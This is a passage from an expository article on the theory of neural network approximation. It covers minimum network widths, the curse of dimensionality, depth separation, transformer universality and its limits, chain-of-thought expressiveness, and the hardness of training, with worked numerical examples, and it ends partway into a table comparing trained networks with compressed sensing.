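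With several outputs, the minimum width depends on how one measures the error. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, found the first exact value for average error. If the inputs can be any real numbers, a ReLU network with d_x inputs and d_y outputs needs a width of exactly max(d_x + 1, d_y).

Earlier constructions kept all the inputs and outputs side by side in every layer, which takes d_x + d_y units. Park and colleagues avoided this by packing the input into one number. Their encoder rounds each input to a few binary digits and writes the digits one after another. For example, 0.25 is 0.01 in binary and 0.75 is 0.11, so with two digits each the pair becomes 0.0111, or 0.4375. A second part of the network maps this code to a code for the output, and a third part decodes that into the separate outputs. The middle part is in effect a lookup table,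 and its numbers mean little to anyone who does not know the code.

The result depends on how error is measured, because rounding has jumps. A ReLU network can match these closely on average but not uniformly, since inputs very close to a jump get the wrong code and the output can then be far off. Park and colleagues proved that with one input and two outputs, a ReLU network needs a width of 3 to keep the error small everywhere, but only 2 to keep it small on average. If the network can also use step units, a width of 2 is enough for both.

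Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, showed that the minimum width is slightly smaller, max(d_x, d_y, 2), when the error is averaged over the unit cube. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*, extended this result to a much larger group of activation functions, including the sigmoid, sine and every polynomial of degree two or more. Polynomials fail in networks with one hidden layer because the degree of the output is limited, but each added layer raises the degree, so deeper networks remove that limit.

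For uniform error, the exact minimum width is still unknown in many cases. Kim and colleagues proved that the width must be at least d_y + 1 when d_y is greater than d_x but no more than twice as large. Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024), in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*, showed that it must be at least d_x + 1 for monotone activation functions with bounded slope when there are at least as many inputs as outputs. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, found that the minimum for ELU and SELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU, is exactly 2d_x + 1 when there are twice as many outputs as inputs. They also list an upper bound for ReLU by Hwang (2023) of max(2d_x + 1, d_y) + 1.

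| Error | Inputs | Activation function | Width for 10 inputs and 1 output | Width for 10 inputs and 20 outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Unit cube | ReLU | 11 | 21 or 22 | Hanin and Sellke; Kim and colleagues; Hwang |
| Uniform | Unit cube | ELU, SELU | 11 | 21 | Yang and colleagues |
| Average | Unit cube | ReLU and many others | 10 | 20 | Kim and colleagues; Shin and colleagues |
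| Average | All real numbers | ReLU | 11 | 20 | Park and colleagues |

The differences between these widths are small. A network just above the minimum width may still need far more layers than anyone could build, so the minimum is a poor guide to the network's total size.

### Why every extra input is expensive

The depth in Hanin's construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d, and no other construction can avoid exponential growth for general targets. This follows from a counting argument. If we divide the cube into cells with sides of 1/4 and place a cone of height 1/8 in each cell, pointing up or down, the resulting function has Lipschitz constant 1. There are 4^d cells, so the choice of directions gives 2^(4^d) different targets.

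An approximation with a uniform error of 0.1 must have the right sign at the tip of every cone, so it cannot be that close to two of these targets. A network of fixed design that can approximate any of them therefore needs a different setting of its weights for each target, and the weights must hold at least 4^d bits of information. At 16 bits per weight, ten inputs require 65,536 weights and 20 inputs require about 69 billion, roughly the size of Chinchilla. The argument does not depend on how the model works, so it also applies to tables and decision trees.

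Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989) gives the classical lower bound. It applies to the class of all functions with r bounded derivatives, and to any approximation method with n parameters in which a small change in the target causes only a small change in the parameters. The worst error over this class cannot fall faster than n^(−r/d). For r = 1, halving the error takes 2^d times as many parameters. Extra smoothness helps because the exponent depends on the ratio of r to d.

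A network's parameters need not change gradually with the target. Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2017) proves a weaker lower bound without this condition: the number of weights must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/(2r)). His *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) shows that deep, narrow networks can reach this rate when r = 1. With r = 1, ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 10^10 weights with the condition and 10^5 without it, ignoring constants. So depth can halve the exponent, but the number of weights still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The drawback is that a tiny change in the target may require a completely different set of weights.

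A language model takes far more than 20 numbers as input. If its target could be any function with Lipschitz constant 1, no computer could hold a network guaranteed to approximate it. Since language models do predict text well, the target must be much more regular than the Lipschitz condition requires, or the texts people write must fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and probably both are true.

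### Barron's bound

In *Universal approximation bounds for superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, Barron (1993) described a class of targets for which the required number of units does not have to grow exponentially. His condition uses the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies. Multiplying the size of each wave by its frequency and adding up the results gives a number C:

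C = ∫ |w| |f̂(w)| dw

Here w is the frequency, with one component for each input, and f̂(w) is the size of the wave with that frequency. If C is finite, then for every n some network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units has a mean squared error of at most (2RC)²/n on a ball of inputs with radius R. The number of inputs does not appear in this formula, so with R = 1 and C = 1, 400 units are enough for a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or a thousand.

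In the proof, Barron shows that such a function is an average of step-like units, possibly infinitely many. The average of n units drawn at random differs from the full average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Barron also proved that the curse of dimensionality returns for the same class of functions if the hidden units are the same for every target and only the output weights can change. The worst mean squared error then cannot fall faster than n^(−2/d).

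The bound covers only average error, not uniform error, and C can depend on the number of inputs, d. For the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, which is harmless, but for some other functions it grows exponentially with d, which brings back the curse of dimensionality. The next-token distribution has no formula from which to calculate C.

### What depth can save

Hanin's construction adds affine functions one after another, so its number of straight or flat pieces grows roughly in proportion to its depth. Composing a function with itself can instead multiply the number of pieces each time. Telgarsky, whose work partly inspired Hanin, used this effect in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) to build functions that need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one.

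The building block is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU units can compute it:

T(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

If a second layer applies T again, the graph has two tents, because the first tent takes every value between 0 and 1 twice, once on the way up and once on the way down, and the second layer produces a whole tent each time. Each further layer doubles the number of tents, so ten layers produce 512 tents, made of 1,024 straight pieces, with only 20 units.

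A network with one hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 1,023 units to match this graph. Even a crude approximation needs that many if its uniform error is below 1/2. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,025 evenly spaced points, so the approximation must be above 1/2 at the peaks and below 1/2 at the troughs. It must therefore alternately rise and fall over the 1,024 intervals between those points, which takes at least 1,024 pieces. Counting weights and biases, the deep network has 61 parameters and the shallow one has 3,070. With 20 compositions, the deep network has 40 units and the shallow one more than a million.

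Telgarsky extended the result in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). For every whole number k, networks with about k layers need at least on the order of 2^k units to approximate some networks that have about k³ layers and only a few units per layer. This also holds for average error.

The sawtooth may look like a contrived target, but Yarotsky used it in 2017 to approximate x². If T_s is the tent map composed s times, then

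x² ≈ x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − T_m(x)/4^m

The right-hand side joins 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points on the curve with straight segments, so its uniform error is 1/(4 × 4^m). For m = 10, the error is about 0.00000024, and ten layers of three units can compute the function, with two units in each layer for the tent map and one for the running total. By the argument in the previous section, a single hidden layer needs at least 723 units for the same accuracy, compared with 30 in this network.

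Squares also give products, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Yarotsky used products to build polynomials, and polynomials on small regions to approximate any function with r bounded derivatives. The number of units grows as (1/ε)^(d/r) times log(1/ε), and the depth grows only as log(1/ε). This greatly improves on Hanin's bound for very smooth functions of a few inputs, but the number of units is still exponential for functions of many inputs with few derivatives.

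The savings come from weights matched precisely to the target's structure, and the resulting network can be fragile. Composing ten tent maps gives a sawtooth with a slope of 1,024, so moving the input by less than 0.001 can change the output from 0 to 1. Yarotsky's formula for x² avoids this by dividing the steepest sawtooth by about a million. The journal version of Hanin's article leaves open whether gradient descent could find weights like these from a random start.

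## What is proved for transformers that predict text

The theorems of Hornik and Hanin concern continuous functions of a fixed number of inputs, approximated by networks in which every input has its own weights. Transformers that predict text fit this description badly, because tokens are discrete, texts vary in length, and a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

A transformer that predicts text has a finite number of possible inputs, which makes it easy to prove that some network matches the target function. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes at most 1,024 at a time, which allows about 10^4814 full-length contexts. A large enough network can match the target exactly on all of them, but it could match a table of random numbers just as well. The result also doesn't apply to a network of GPT-2's actual size. At 32 bits per parameter, the 345-million-parameter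 version that von Davier used could store an arbitrary choice of next token for at most about 700 million contexts.

Researchers still appeal to results of this kind. In *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*, Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) wanted to retrain a language model without losing what it had already learned, and they used text sampled from the model in place of its original training text. To motivate this, they start from the premise that transformers are universal approximators and prove that, for texts of T tokens, some setting of the parameters brings the reducible part of the loss, summed over the text, down to at most T(−log(1 − α) + 2η), where α and η can be arbitrarily small. With T = 1,024 and both α and η set to one millionth, the bound is about 0.003. The theorem only establishes that a good setting exists, while the sampled text comes from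 whatever setting training found.

### The theorem of Yun and colleagues

A transformer holds a list of d numbers for each of the n positions in a text. Each list starts as an embedding that represents the token at that position. An attention layer multiplies each list by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it scores that position's query against the key at every position and turns the scores into weights with softmax. It then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by another table of weights, and adds the result to the position's list. An attention layer can run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Next, a feedforward network with one hidden layer processes each position separately. The attention layer and the feedforward network form a block, and a transformer is a stack of blocks.

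Because the weight tables are the same at every position, swapping two input tokens just swaps the corresponding outputs. Mathematicians call such a function permutation equivariant. Without information about position, a transformer of this kind gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same outputs in a different order. The usual remedy is to add a position encoding, a different list of numbers for each position, to the embeddings.

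Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved two theorems about these networks. Let f be a continuous function that turns n lists of d numbers into n lists of d numbers. If f is permutation equivariant and is zero outside some bounded region, then for every finite p ≥ 1 and every ε > 0 there is a transformer g without position encodings such that

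(∫ ‖f(X) − g(X)‖ₚᵖ dX)^(1/p) ≤ ε

With trainable position encodings, the same holds for every continuous f on a compact set, equivariant or not. In both cases, two heads of size 1 and four hidden units per feedforward layer are enough for any n and d. As in Hanin's theorem, the width stays fixed and the depth can grow without limit.

The proof builds a lookup table in three stages:

1. Feedforward layers round every input number down to a grid with spacing δ. The target is continuous, so it changes little within one cell of a fine grid.
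2. Attention layers give each position a code that depends on the entire sequence. Yun and colleagues call this a contextual mapping.
3. More feedforward layers look up each code and return the output that the target requires there.

The second stage is the difficult one because the word "I" needs different codes in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", but attention only compares tokens in pairs. Averaging all the tokens would not always distinguish one sentence from another. If each token is a single number, the pair 0 and 0.75 has the same average as the pair 0.25 and 0.5.

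Yun and colleagues instead use a series of attention layers, one for each grid value from low to high. Each layer raises any token with its grid value by 1/δ times the gap between the largest and smallest numbers currently in the sequence. Suppose δ is 1/4, and the tokens "I", "agree" and "disagree" are represented by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In "I agree", one layer raises "I" by 4 × 0.25 to 1.25, and the next raises "agree" by 4 × 0.75 to 3.5. A final layer adds 64 times the largest number (64 × 3.5 = 224) to both, so the codes are 225.25 and 227.5. In "I disagree", the same method produces 434.25 and 438.75. The code for "I" now depends on the other word, so a feedforward layer can respond to that word using only the code for "I".

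These layers pick the single largest score instead of using softmax, and their feedforward units use activation functions with jumps. In the last part of the proof, Yun and colleagues approximate both with ordinary softmax and ReLU layers.

The text "agree I" would have the same codes as those above, in a different order. With position encodings of 0 for the first position and 1 for the second, "I agree" becomes 0.25 and 1.5, while "agree I" becomes 0.5 and 1.25, so the two texts no longer contain the same numbers. Position encodings also solve the problem of repeated tokens, since the coding scheme works only when all the tokens in a sequence differ. Sequences with repeats take up a negligible part of the grid when δ is small, but ordinary sentences often repeat words.

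The theorem bounds only the error averaged over the volume of the input space. Actual texts are a finite set of points in that space and have no volume, so a transformer could meet the bound and still be wrong on every text that anyone could type. The proof also uses attention layers in which each position attends to the whole sequence, whereas in GPT-2 each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

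The construction also needs an enormous number of layers, on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) with position encodings. Von Davier's model has 24 layers, with d = 1,024 numbers per token and n = 1,024 positions. With those dimensions, the construction would need more than 10^315,000 layers, ignoring constants, even on a grid with only two values per number (δ = 1/2). Yun and colleagues point out that, as with feedforward networks, no construction can avoid this growth in the worst case.

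They doubted that practical transformers, with their limited depth, compute exact contextual mappings. In experiments with BERT, a 12-layer transformer, they replaced the attention layers nearest the input with a simpler layer that mixes only nearby tokens. Performance improved when they replaced one or two layers but got worse when they replaced more.

### When the context does the approximating

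Users of a language model usually change the prompt rather than the weights. In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to make a fixed model perform a new task. In *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Ma, Xu and Cai (2025) asked whether the right prompt can make a fixed transformer with one attention layer approximate any continuous function.

In their setup, the prompt is a list of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a query x. If an activation function σ such as ReLU takes the place of softmax, the output simplifies to

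y₁σ(x₁·Mx) + y₂σ(x₂·Mx) + … + yₙσ(xₙ·Mx)

up to a fixed multiplication, where M comes from the fixed weights. This is a network with one hidden layer, as in Hornik's theorem, and each item in the prompt acts as one hidden unit. If the items can be any real numbers, the classical theorems apply, and a long enough prompt can approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

Real prompts use a finite vocabulary, which allows only finitely many different units. If x is a single number and the vocabulary allows three ReLU units, every prompt produces a curve that can bend only at the same three places. Repeating an item changes how sharply the curve bends but never adds a new bend. Ma and colleagues prove that one layer without position encodings cannot be universal in this setting, and that the same holds for softmax.

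Adding a position encoding shifts xᵢ by a different amount at each position, so one token can provide a new unit every time it appears. The transformer becomes universal if these shifted values come arbitrarily close to every possible list of input weights. The output weights also need only a few values, such as 1, −1, √2 and 0, because sums of these can come arbitrarily close to any number. For example, six items with √2 and eight with −1 add up to about 0.485, a rough approximation of 0.5, and longer combinations can get closer. Items at unsuitable positions get the value 0 and have no effect.

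The positive result doesn't cover standard language models, because Ma and colleagues proved it for activation functions that act on one number at a time, not softmax. It also requires prompts of unlimited length and a query that is a list of real numbers instead of a token.

### Firm and fragile results

Many other designs are universal in the sense of Yun and colleagues. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) review these results in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* and consider universality robust as long as information can still travel between all positions. Sparse attention, in which each token reads only a few others, is enough if every token reads itself and the connections link all the tokens. This can be done with a number of connections proportional to n instead of n². One attention layer with one head is enough if the feedforward part is large,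 and two attention layers are enough without a feedforward part. Some of the later proofs bound the largest error instead of the average, which removes the problem of texts having no volume.

Other guarantees depend on details of the design. Abbasi and Hooshmand describe a proof by Luo and colleagues that some transformers with relative position encodings are not universal. These encodings adjust the attention weights according to the distance between two tokens, and add nothing to the embeddings. If a text repeats one token, attention averages identical values. The weights add up to 1, so the average is that same value, whatever the distances. The network therefore gives the same output at every position and cannot number the positions. A special token at the start of the text would avoid the problem in this example.

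They also report poor approximation rates for smooth functions, with some targets requiring excessively large transformers. Their open questions include whether training can find the approximating networks and what transformers can express when the inputs are discrete, as in text.

### The softmax bottleneck

The last step of a standard language model limits which distributions it can produce, however large the rest of the network is. The network turns the context c into a list h of d numbers. Each word x in the vocabulary has a list w of d numbers, and its score is the dot product h·w. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) showed in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that when d is small, the model cannot match some targets, even if h can be any function of the context.

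The argument uses a table of log-probabilities with one row per context and one column per word. The rank of a table is the smallest number of basic rows whose weighted sums can produce every row. Each row of scores h·w is a weighted sum of the same d basic rows, so the table of scores has rank at most d. Converting scores to log-probabilities with softmax subtracts the same constant from every score in a row. This can add 1 to the rank, so the model's table of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, the model is wrong on at least one context.

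The simplest example has d = 1 and three words with w equal to −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h, so the middle word has probability

1 / (e^(−h) + 1 + e^h)

The middle word's probability is largest at h = 0, where all three words have probability 1/3. For any other h, one of the outer words has a higher score, so the middle word can never be the single most probable word. Suppose the true probabilities after some context are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The model's lowest possible loss is then 1.099, at h = 0, compared with the irreducible 0.639. More layers would not reduce this loss, because they only change how the network computes h, but a second dimension would, because the middle word could then have its own direction.

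Von Davier's model has d = 1,024 and 50,257 tokens, so its table of log-probabilities has rank at most 1,025. This limit matters only if the table for real language has a higher rank. Nobody can measure that rank directly because the true probabilities are unknown, but Yang and colleagues suspected that it is high because language is full of words whose likelihood depends on context. For example, "Korea" is a likely word after "north" in an article about international politics but not in a textbook on American history. Making d as large as the vocabulary would remove the limit, but for GPT-2 this would take about 2.5 billion output weights, seven times the size of von Davier's entire model.

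Their solution was to average several softmax distributions, each with its own h. The logarithm of an average is not a weighted sum of the separate scores, so the rank can be much higher. They tested this on Penn Treebank, a standard text dataset, with recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. The mixture reduced perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The result supports their hypothesis about language but does not prove it, because a mixture could also help for other reasons.

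A mixture would not fix the three-word example either, because each distribution in it gives the middle word a probability of at most 1/3, so their average does too. High rank is necessary for an exact match but not sufficient.

### Texts of any length

In their theorem, Yun and colleagues fix the length n and then choose a network, while other researchers fix the network and let the text grow. These researchers usually study yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols. A standard example is PARITY, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. This problem is easy for recurrent networks because they read from left to right and need to remember only whether the count so far is odd or even.

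Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) shows that attention has trouble with problems like PARITY, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and that it cannot imitate every machine with a finite memory. Attention takes averages, and changing one bit in a string of 1,000 moves a plain average by only 0.001, even though it reverses the answer to PARITY. Chiang and Cholak's *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) summarises Hahn's result as showing that the transformer becomes less confident as strings get longer, until its loss approaches that of a coin toss.

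A small difference can still have the right sign. Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that answers PARITY correctly for every string. They also brought its loss as close to zero as they liked with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers at each position and can magnify tiny differences.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit that layer normalisation does not remove. If a transformer's numbers have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Some of the gates can test whether most of their inputs are 1. PARITY is in TC⁰, but most computer scientists believe that evaluating long nested logical formulas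 is not, though nobody has proved this.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallel computation. A transformer processes all positions at once in a fixed number of layers. This makes training on huge amounts of text practical, but it means that few steps can use the results of earlier ones. They expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits.

These results are consistent with universal approximation. For any given length, some transformer can evaluate every formula of that length, but longer formulas may need a transformer with more layers. GPT-2 takes at most 1,024 tokens as input, so the results do not strictly rule out any task for it. They suggest which tasks become harder for a network of fixed depth as the text gets longer.

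### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can also perform more steps in sequence by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of the next input, so the network runs again with the earlier results available. For PARITY with the string 1011, the model could write "odd, odd, even, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so the model never has to extract the answer from an average over the whole string.

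In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much chain-of-thought steps add to a transformer's expressive power. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result for polynomially many steps, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the case with no limit on the number of steps.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What transformers can decide |
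|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with memory on the order of log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed finite memory can solve, and some others |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide |

The number of steps also roughly determines the computing time. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), r written steps are enough for a transformer to do anything that a Turing machine can do in about r steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's computation in about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

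Turing completeness is the ability to simulate every Turing machine. Yun and colleagues stress that it neither implies universal approximation nor follows from it, since it concerns computation on discrete symbols, while universal approximation concerns continuous functions.

Writing steps first also changes the estimation problem, because the model then predicts the answer from a context that includes those steps. Ordinary web text usually gives an answer without its working, so a model predicting this text must still produce the answer's probability in a single run of the network. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the theorems also don't establish that a model will learn to write useful steps.

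### What rounding changes

Many of these proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Precision on the order of log n bits is a compromise, since it grows only slowly with n, the length of the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to precision well beyond what is practical to compute with, so the limit is not just an effect of allowing too few bits.

Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, studied transformers that use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With exact arithmetic, a transformer without position encodings must be permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs in the same way. With floating-point arithmetic it need not be, because rounded sums can depend on the order of the terms, so it can compute some functions that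 depend on word order. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

They also proved that floating-point transformers can compute every permutation-equivariant function when the text's length is bounded, but not when it is large. In the three-digit example, a count that goes up by 1 each time stops at 1,000, which suggests one difficulty with long texts. They also showed that adding position encodings to the embeddings can reduce what the network is able to represent. If two embeddings contain 0.001 and 0.002 and the encoding adds 1, both sums round to 1.00 and the difference between the tokens is lost. In Yun and colleagues' proof, by contrast, adding an encoding never loses information.

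### A random transformer that can simulate others

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) uses "universal" in another sense. The paper fixes all of a transformer's weights except its embedding, the table that turns each input into a list of numbers. The transformer is universal for a class of smaller transformers if, for each member of the class, some embedding makes it compute exactly the same outputs as that member on every input of any length.

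Surprisingly, random weights are enough. Consider transformers with attention layers only, and let H be the number of heads per layer, L the number of layers, d the size of each head and k the number of inputs per token. If a larger transformer with the same H and L has weights drawn from a continuous distribution, such as the bell curve, it is universal with probability 1 when its embedding has at least

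m = 2H(H^L − 1)d / (H − 1) + H^L·k

numbers per token, for H of 2 or more. With a single head, the size needs to grow only in proportion to L.

The formula contains H^L because information can pass through a different head in each layer, which gives H^L possible paths through the network. Liu and colleagues store the target transformer's weights for all these paths in the embedding, so the fixed layers only need to read out each part when it is needed. They first proved this with fixed weights of 0 and 1, then showed that random weights also work unless certain matrices are degenerate, which has probability zero.

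With 2 heads, 3 layers, heads of size 28 and 30 inputs per token, m is 1,024. For an attention-only transformer with the dimensions of von Davier's model (24 layers of 16 heads), m is about 10^32. Liu and colleagues proved that any method that reproduces the target's attention weights exactly needs at least H^(L/2) numbers per token. Other methods might need fewer.

The proof extends to skip connections and some kinds of feedforward layer, but not to standard layer normalisation, because the mean and variance of a list change when the list gets longer. Layer normalisation still made training easier in experiments. In one task, the model had to find a token by following two links back through a sequence, where guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. When the attention weights were random and only the embedding and the final output table were trained, the attention-only model was right 30.5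 per cent of the time. Adding skip connections and layer normalisation raised this to 85.7 per cent. A suitable embedding exists for the attention-only model, so training did not find it or an equally good one.

Universal approximation allows a different network for every target and tolerance. Liu and colleagues prove that a single set of attention weights can exactly simulate every transformer of a given size, though transformers of that size cannot compute every function. Because the attention weights are the same for every target, the embedding contains all the information about which one the network is simulating.

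## Whether training finds the approximating network

Liu and colleagues knew that a suitable embedding existed for their attention-only transformer, but training did not find it. The same thing can happen with a single weight. Suppose a network consists of one unit, ReLU(wx), and the only training example has input 1 and output 1. The weight w = 1 fits it exactly. But if training starts at w = −0.5, the output is 0 and stays 0 under any small change to w. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes w.

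Restarting from a positive weight solves this problem. For larger networks, it is less clear whether any training method can reliably find good weights in reasonable time.

### Training is hard in the worst case

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest considered a network in which two hidden threshold units read n inputs, each 0 or 1, and a third threshold unit reads their outputs. The problem is to decide, given a list of examples labelled plus or minus, whether any weights and thresholds classify all of them correctly. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, like the travelling salesman problem. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

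The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. The task in set splitting is to divide items into two teams so that no group on a given list ends up entirely in one team. Suppose there are three items and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The minus examples are the single items, 100, 010 and 001. The plus examples are the groups, 110 and 011, together with 000. Each hidden unit separates some of the minus examples from 000, and the items it separates form a team. If a team contained a whole group, the unit would separate that group's plus example too, because a group's weighted sum is the total of its items' weighted sums. Six extra examples rule out other ways of combining the hidden units, so suitable weights exist exactly when a suitable division exists (here, {1, 3} and {2}).

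ReLU units need a different proof. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is NP-hard to minimise the squared error of a single ReLU unit, or even to get within a large factor of the minimum.

The hard part is deciding which examples should turn the unit on. After that, finding the best weights is a standard problem. With 1,000 examples and no bias, a unit with two inputs has at most 2,000 on-off patterns, and one with three inputs has about a million, so it is possible to try them all. A unit with 1,000 inputs can have 2^1000 patterns, which is far too many to try.

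A single unit is also easy to train if some weights fit every example exactly. Each example with a positive output y then gives the equation w·x = y, each example with an output of zero gives the inequality w·x ≤ 0, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. With two or more units, training is NP-hard even when an exact fit exists.

Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general problem is probably harder still. Deciding whether some weights bring the total error below a threshold is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect that problem to lie outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

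These results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every fast training method fails on some training sets, but ordinary text need not be among them. The results also assume a particular small network. Blum and Rivest point out that a different network or input encoding might make the same examples easy to learn. For instance, training their network is still NP-complete if its output unit computes the exclusive-or of its two inputs and the network's own inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming can train that unit quickly.

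Goel and colleagues found a similar difference for one ReLU unit with weights and outputs of limited size. Finding a unit whose error is within ε of the lowest possible takes time that grows as 2^(1/ε²), assuming a certain graph problem is as hard as it seems. If the answer can be another kind of function, a known method takes only about 2^(1/ε). For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the two times are about 10^30 steps and 1,024 steps.

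### The theory-to-practice gap

Unlimited computing time would not be enough if the examples lacked the necessary information. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) compares two rates to show how large this problem is.

The approximation rate α describes how fast the error falls as the network grows. A target has rate α if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights approximates it with uniform error at most n^(−α). The sample rate β describes how fast the error can fall as the number of samples grows. It is the largest exponent for which some algorithm, given the target's exact values at m points, guarantees an error of at most a constant times m^(−β) for every target in the class. The algorithm may select the points in any way, including at random, and process the values in any way. This includes stochastic gradient descent,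 so the limit applies to it too.

For networks, β is far from equal to α, even though n samples might seem enough to determine n weights. The corresponding equality does hold for polynomials.

Consider a cube with ten inputs, divided into cells with sides of 1/4. There are 1,048,576 cells, so half a million samples leave more than half of them empty. Let the target be zero everywhere except for a spike in one cell with centre c:

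f(x) = ReLU(1/8 − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x₁₀ − c₁₀|)

A network of only 21 ReLU units computes this function exactly. But if the spike is in a cell with no sample points, every sample has the value 0 whether the spike points up, points down or is missing. The algorithm's uniform error must therefore be at least 1/8 for at least one of these targets. Choosing the sample points at random does not help, because the spike could be in any cell.

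With m samples, the empty cells have sides of about m^(−1/d), where d is the number of inputs. The spike has to become narrower as m grows. It must also become lower, because a small network with limited weights cannot be arbitrarily steep. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that for uniform error the sample rate is exactly

β = (1/d) × α / (γ + α), with γ = θL + ⌊L/2⌋

Here L is the maximum number of layers, which must be at least 3, and the weights can be as large as about n^θ. The brackets mean rounding down. However large α is, β cannot exceed 1/d, so an error of ε requires on the order of (1/ε)^d samples. If the depth is unlimited, β is zero. The common precaution of penalising large weights during training does not remove the gap.

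The gap is smaller for average error, because a narrow spike takes up little of the cube. For root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that β is at least 1/(2 + 2/α) and at most 3/2. They add that an algorithm that reaches the lower bound need not be fast.

*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) tightened the upper limit to 1/p + 1/d when the error is averaged with exponent p, as in Hornik's first theorem. Both terms seem to come from the spike. It fills about 1/m of the cube, which gives 1/p, and its height shrinks no faster than m^(−1/d), which gives 1/d. The paper also extended the result to networks whose inputs and outputs are functions, such as networks that solve differential equations. For these networks the limit is 1/p, and for uniform error the rate is zero.

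The table gives the rates for ten inputs, three layers, weights of at most 1 and a very fast approximation rate of α = 10.

| What grows | Error | Rate | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Uniform | 10 | 1.07 times |
| Number of samples | Uniform | 1/11 | 2,048 times |
| Number of samples | Root mean square | Between 0.45 and 0.6 | 3.2 to 4.6 times |

These limits apply when all one knows about the target is that networks approximate it well. A language model's target may have more structure, which would make it easier to learn. But text provides less information than the theorem allows, because each position shows only one token drawn from the next-token distribution, not the distribution itself.

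### Experiments with known targets

The name "theory-to-practice gap" comes from earlier experiments by Adcock and Dexter (2020), reported in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They trained ReLU networks on functions with known formulas so that they could measure the error directly. They tried many network sizes, up to 20 layers of 800 units, and trained each design 20 times. For most target functions, they used at most about 1,000 samples.

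The comparison method was compressed sensing, which fits a polynomial with about 3,000 possible terms and favours solutions in which most coefficients are close to zero.

| Target | Inputs | Best trained networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
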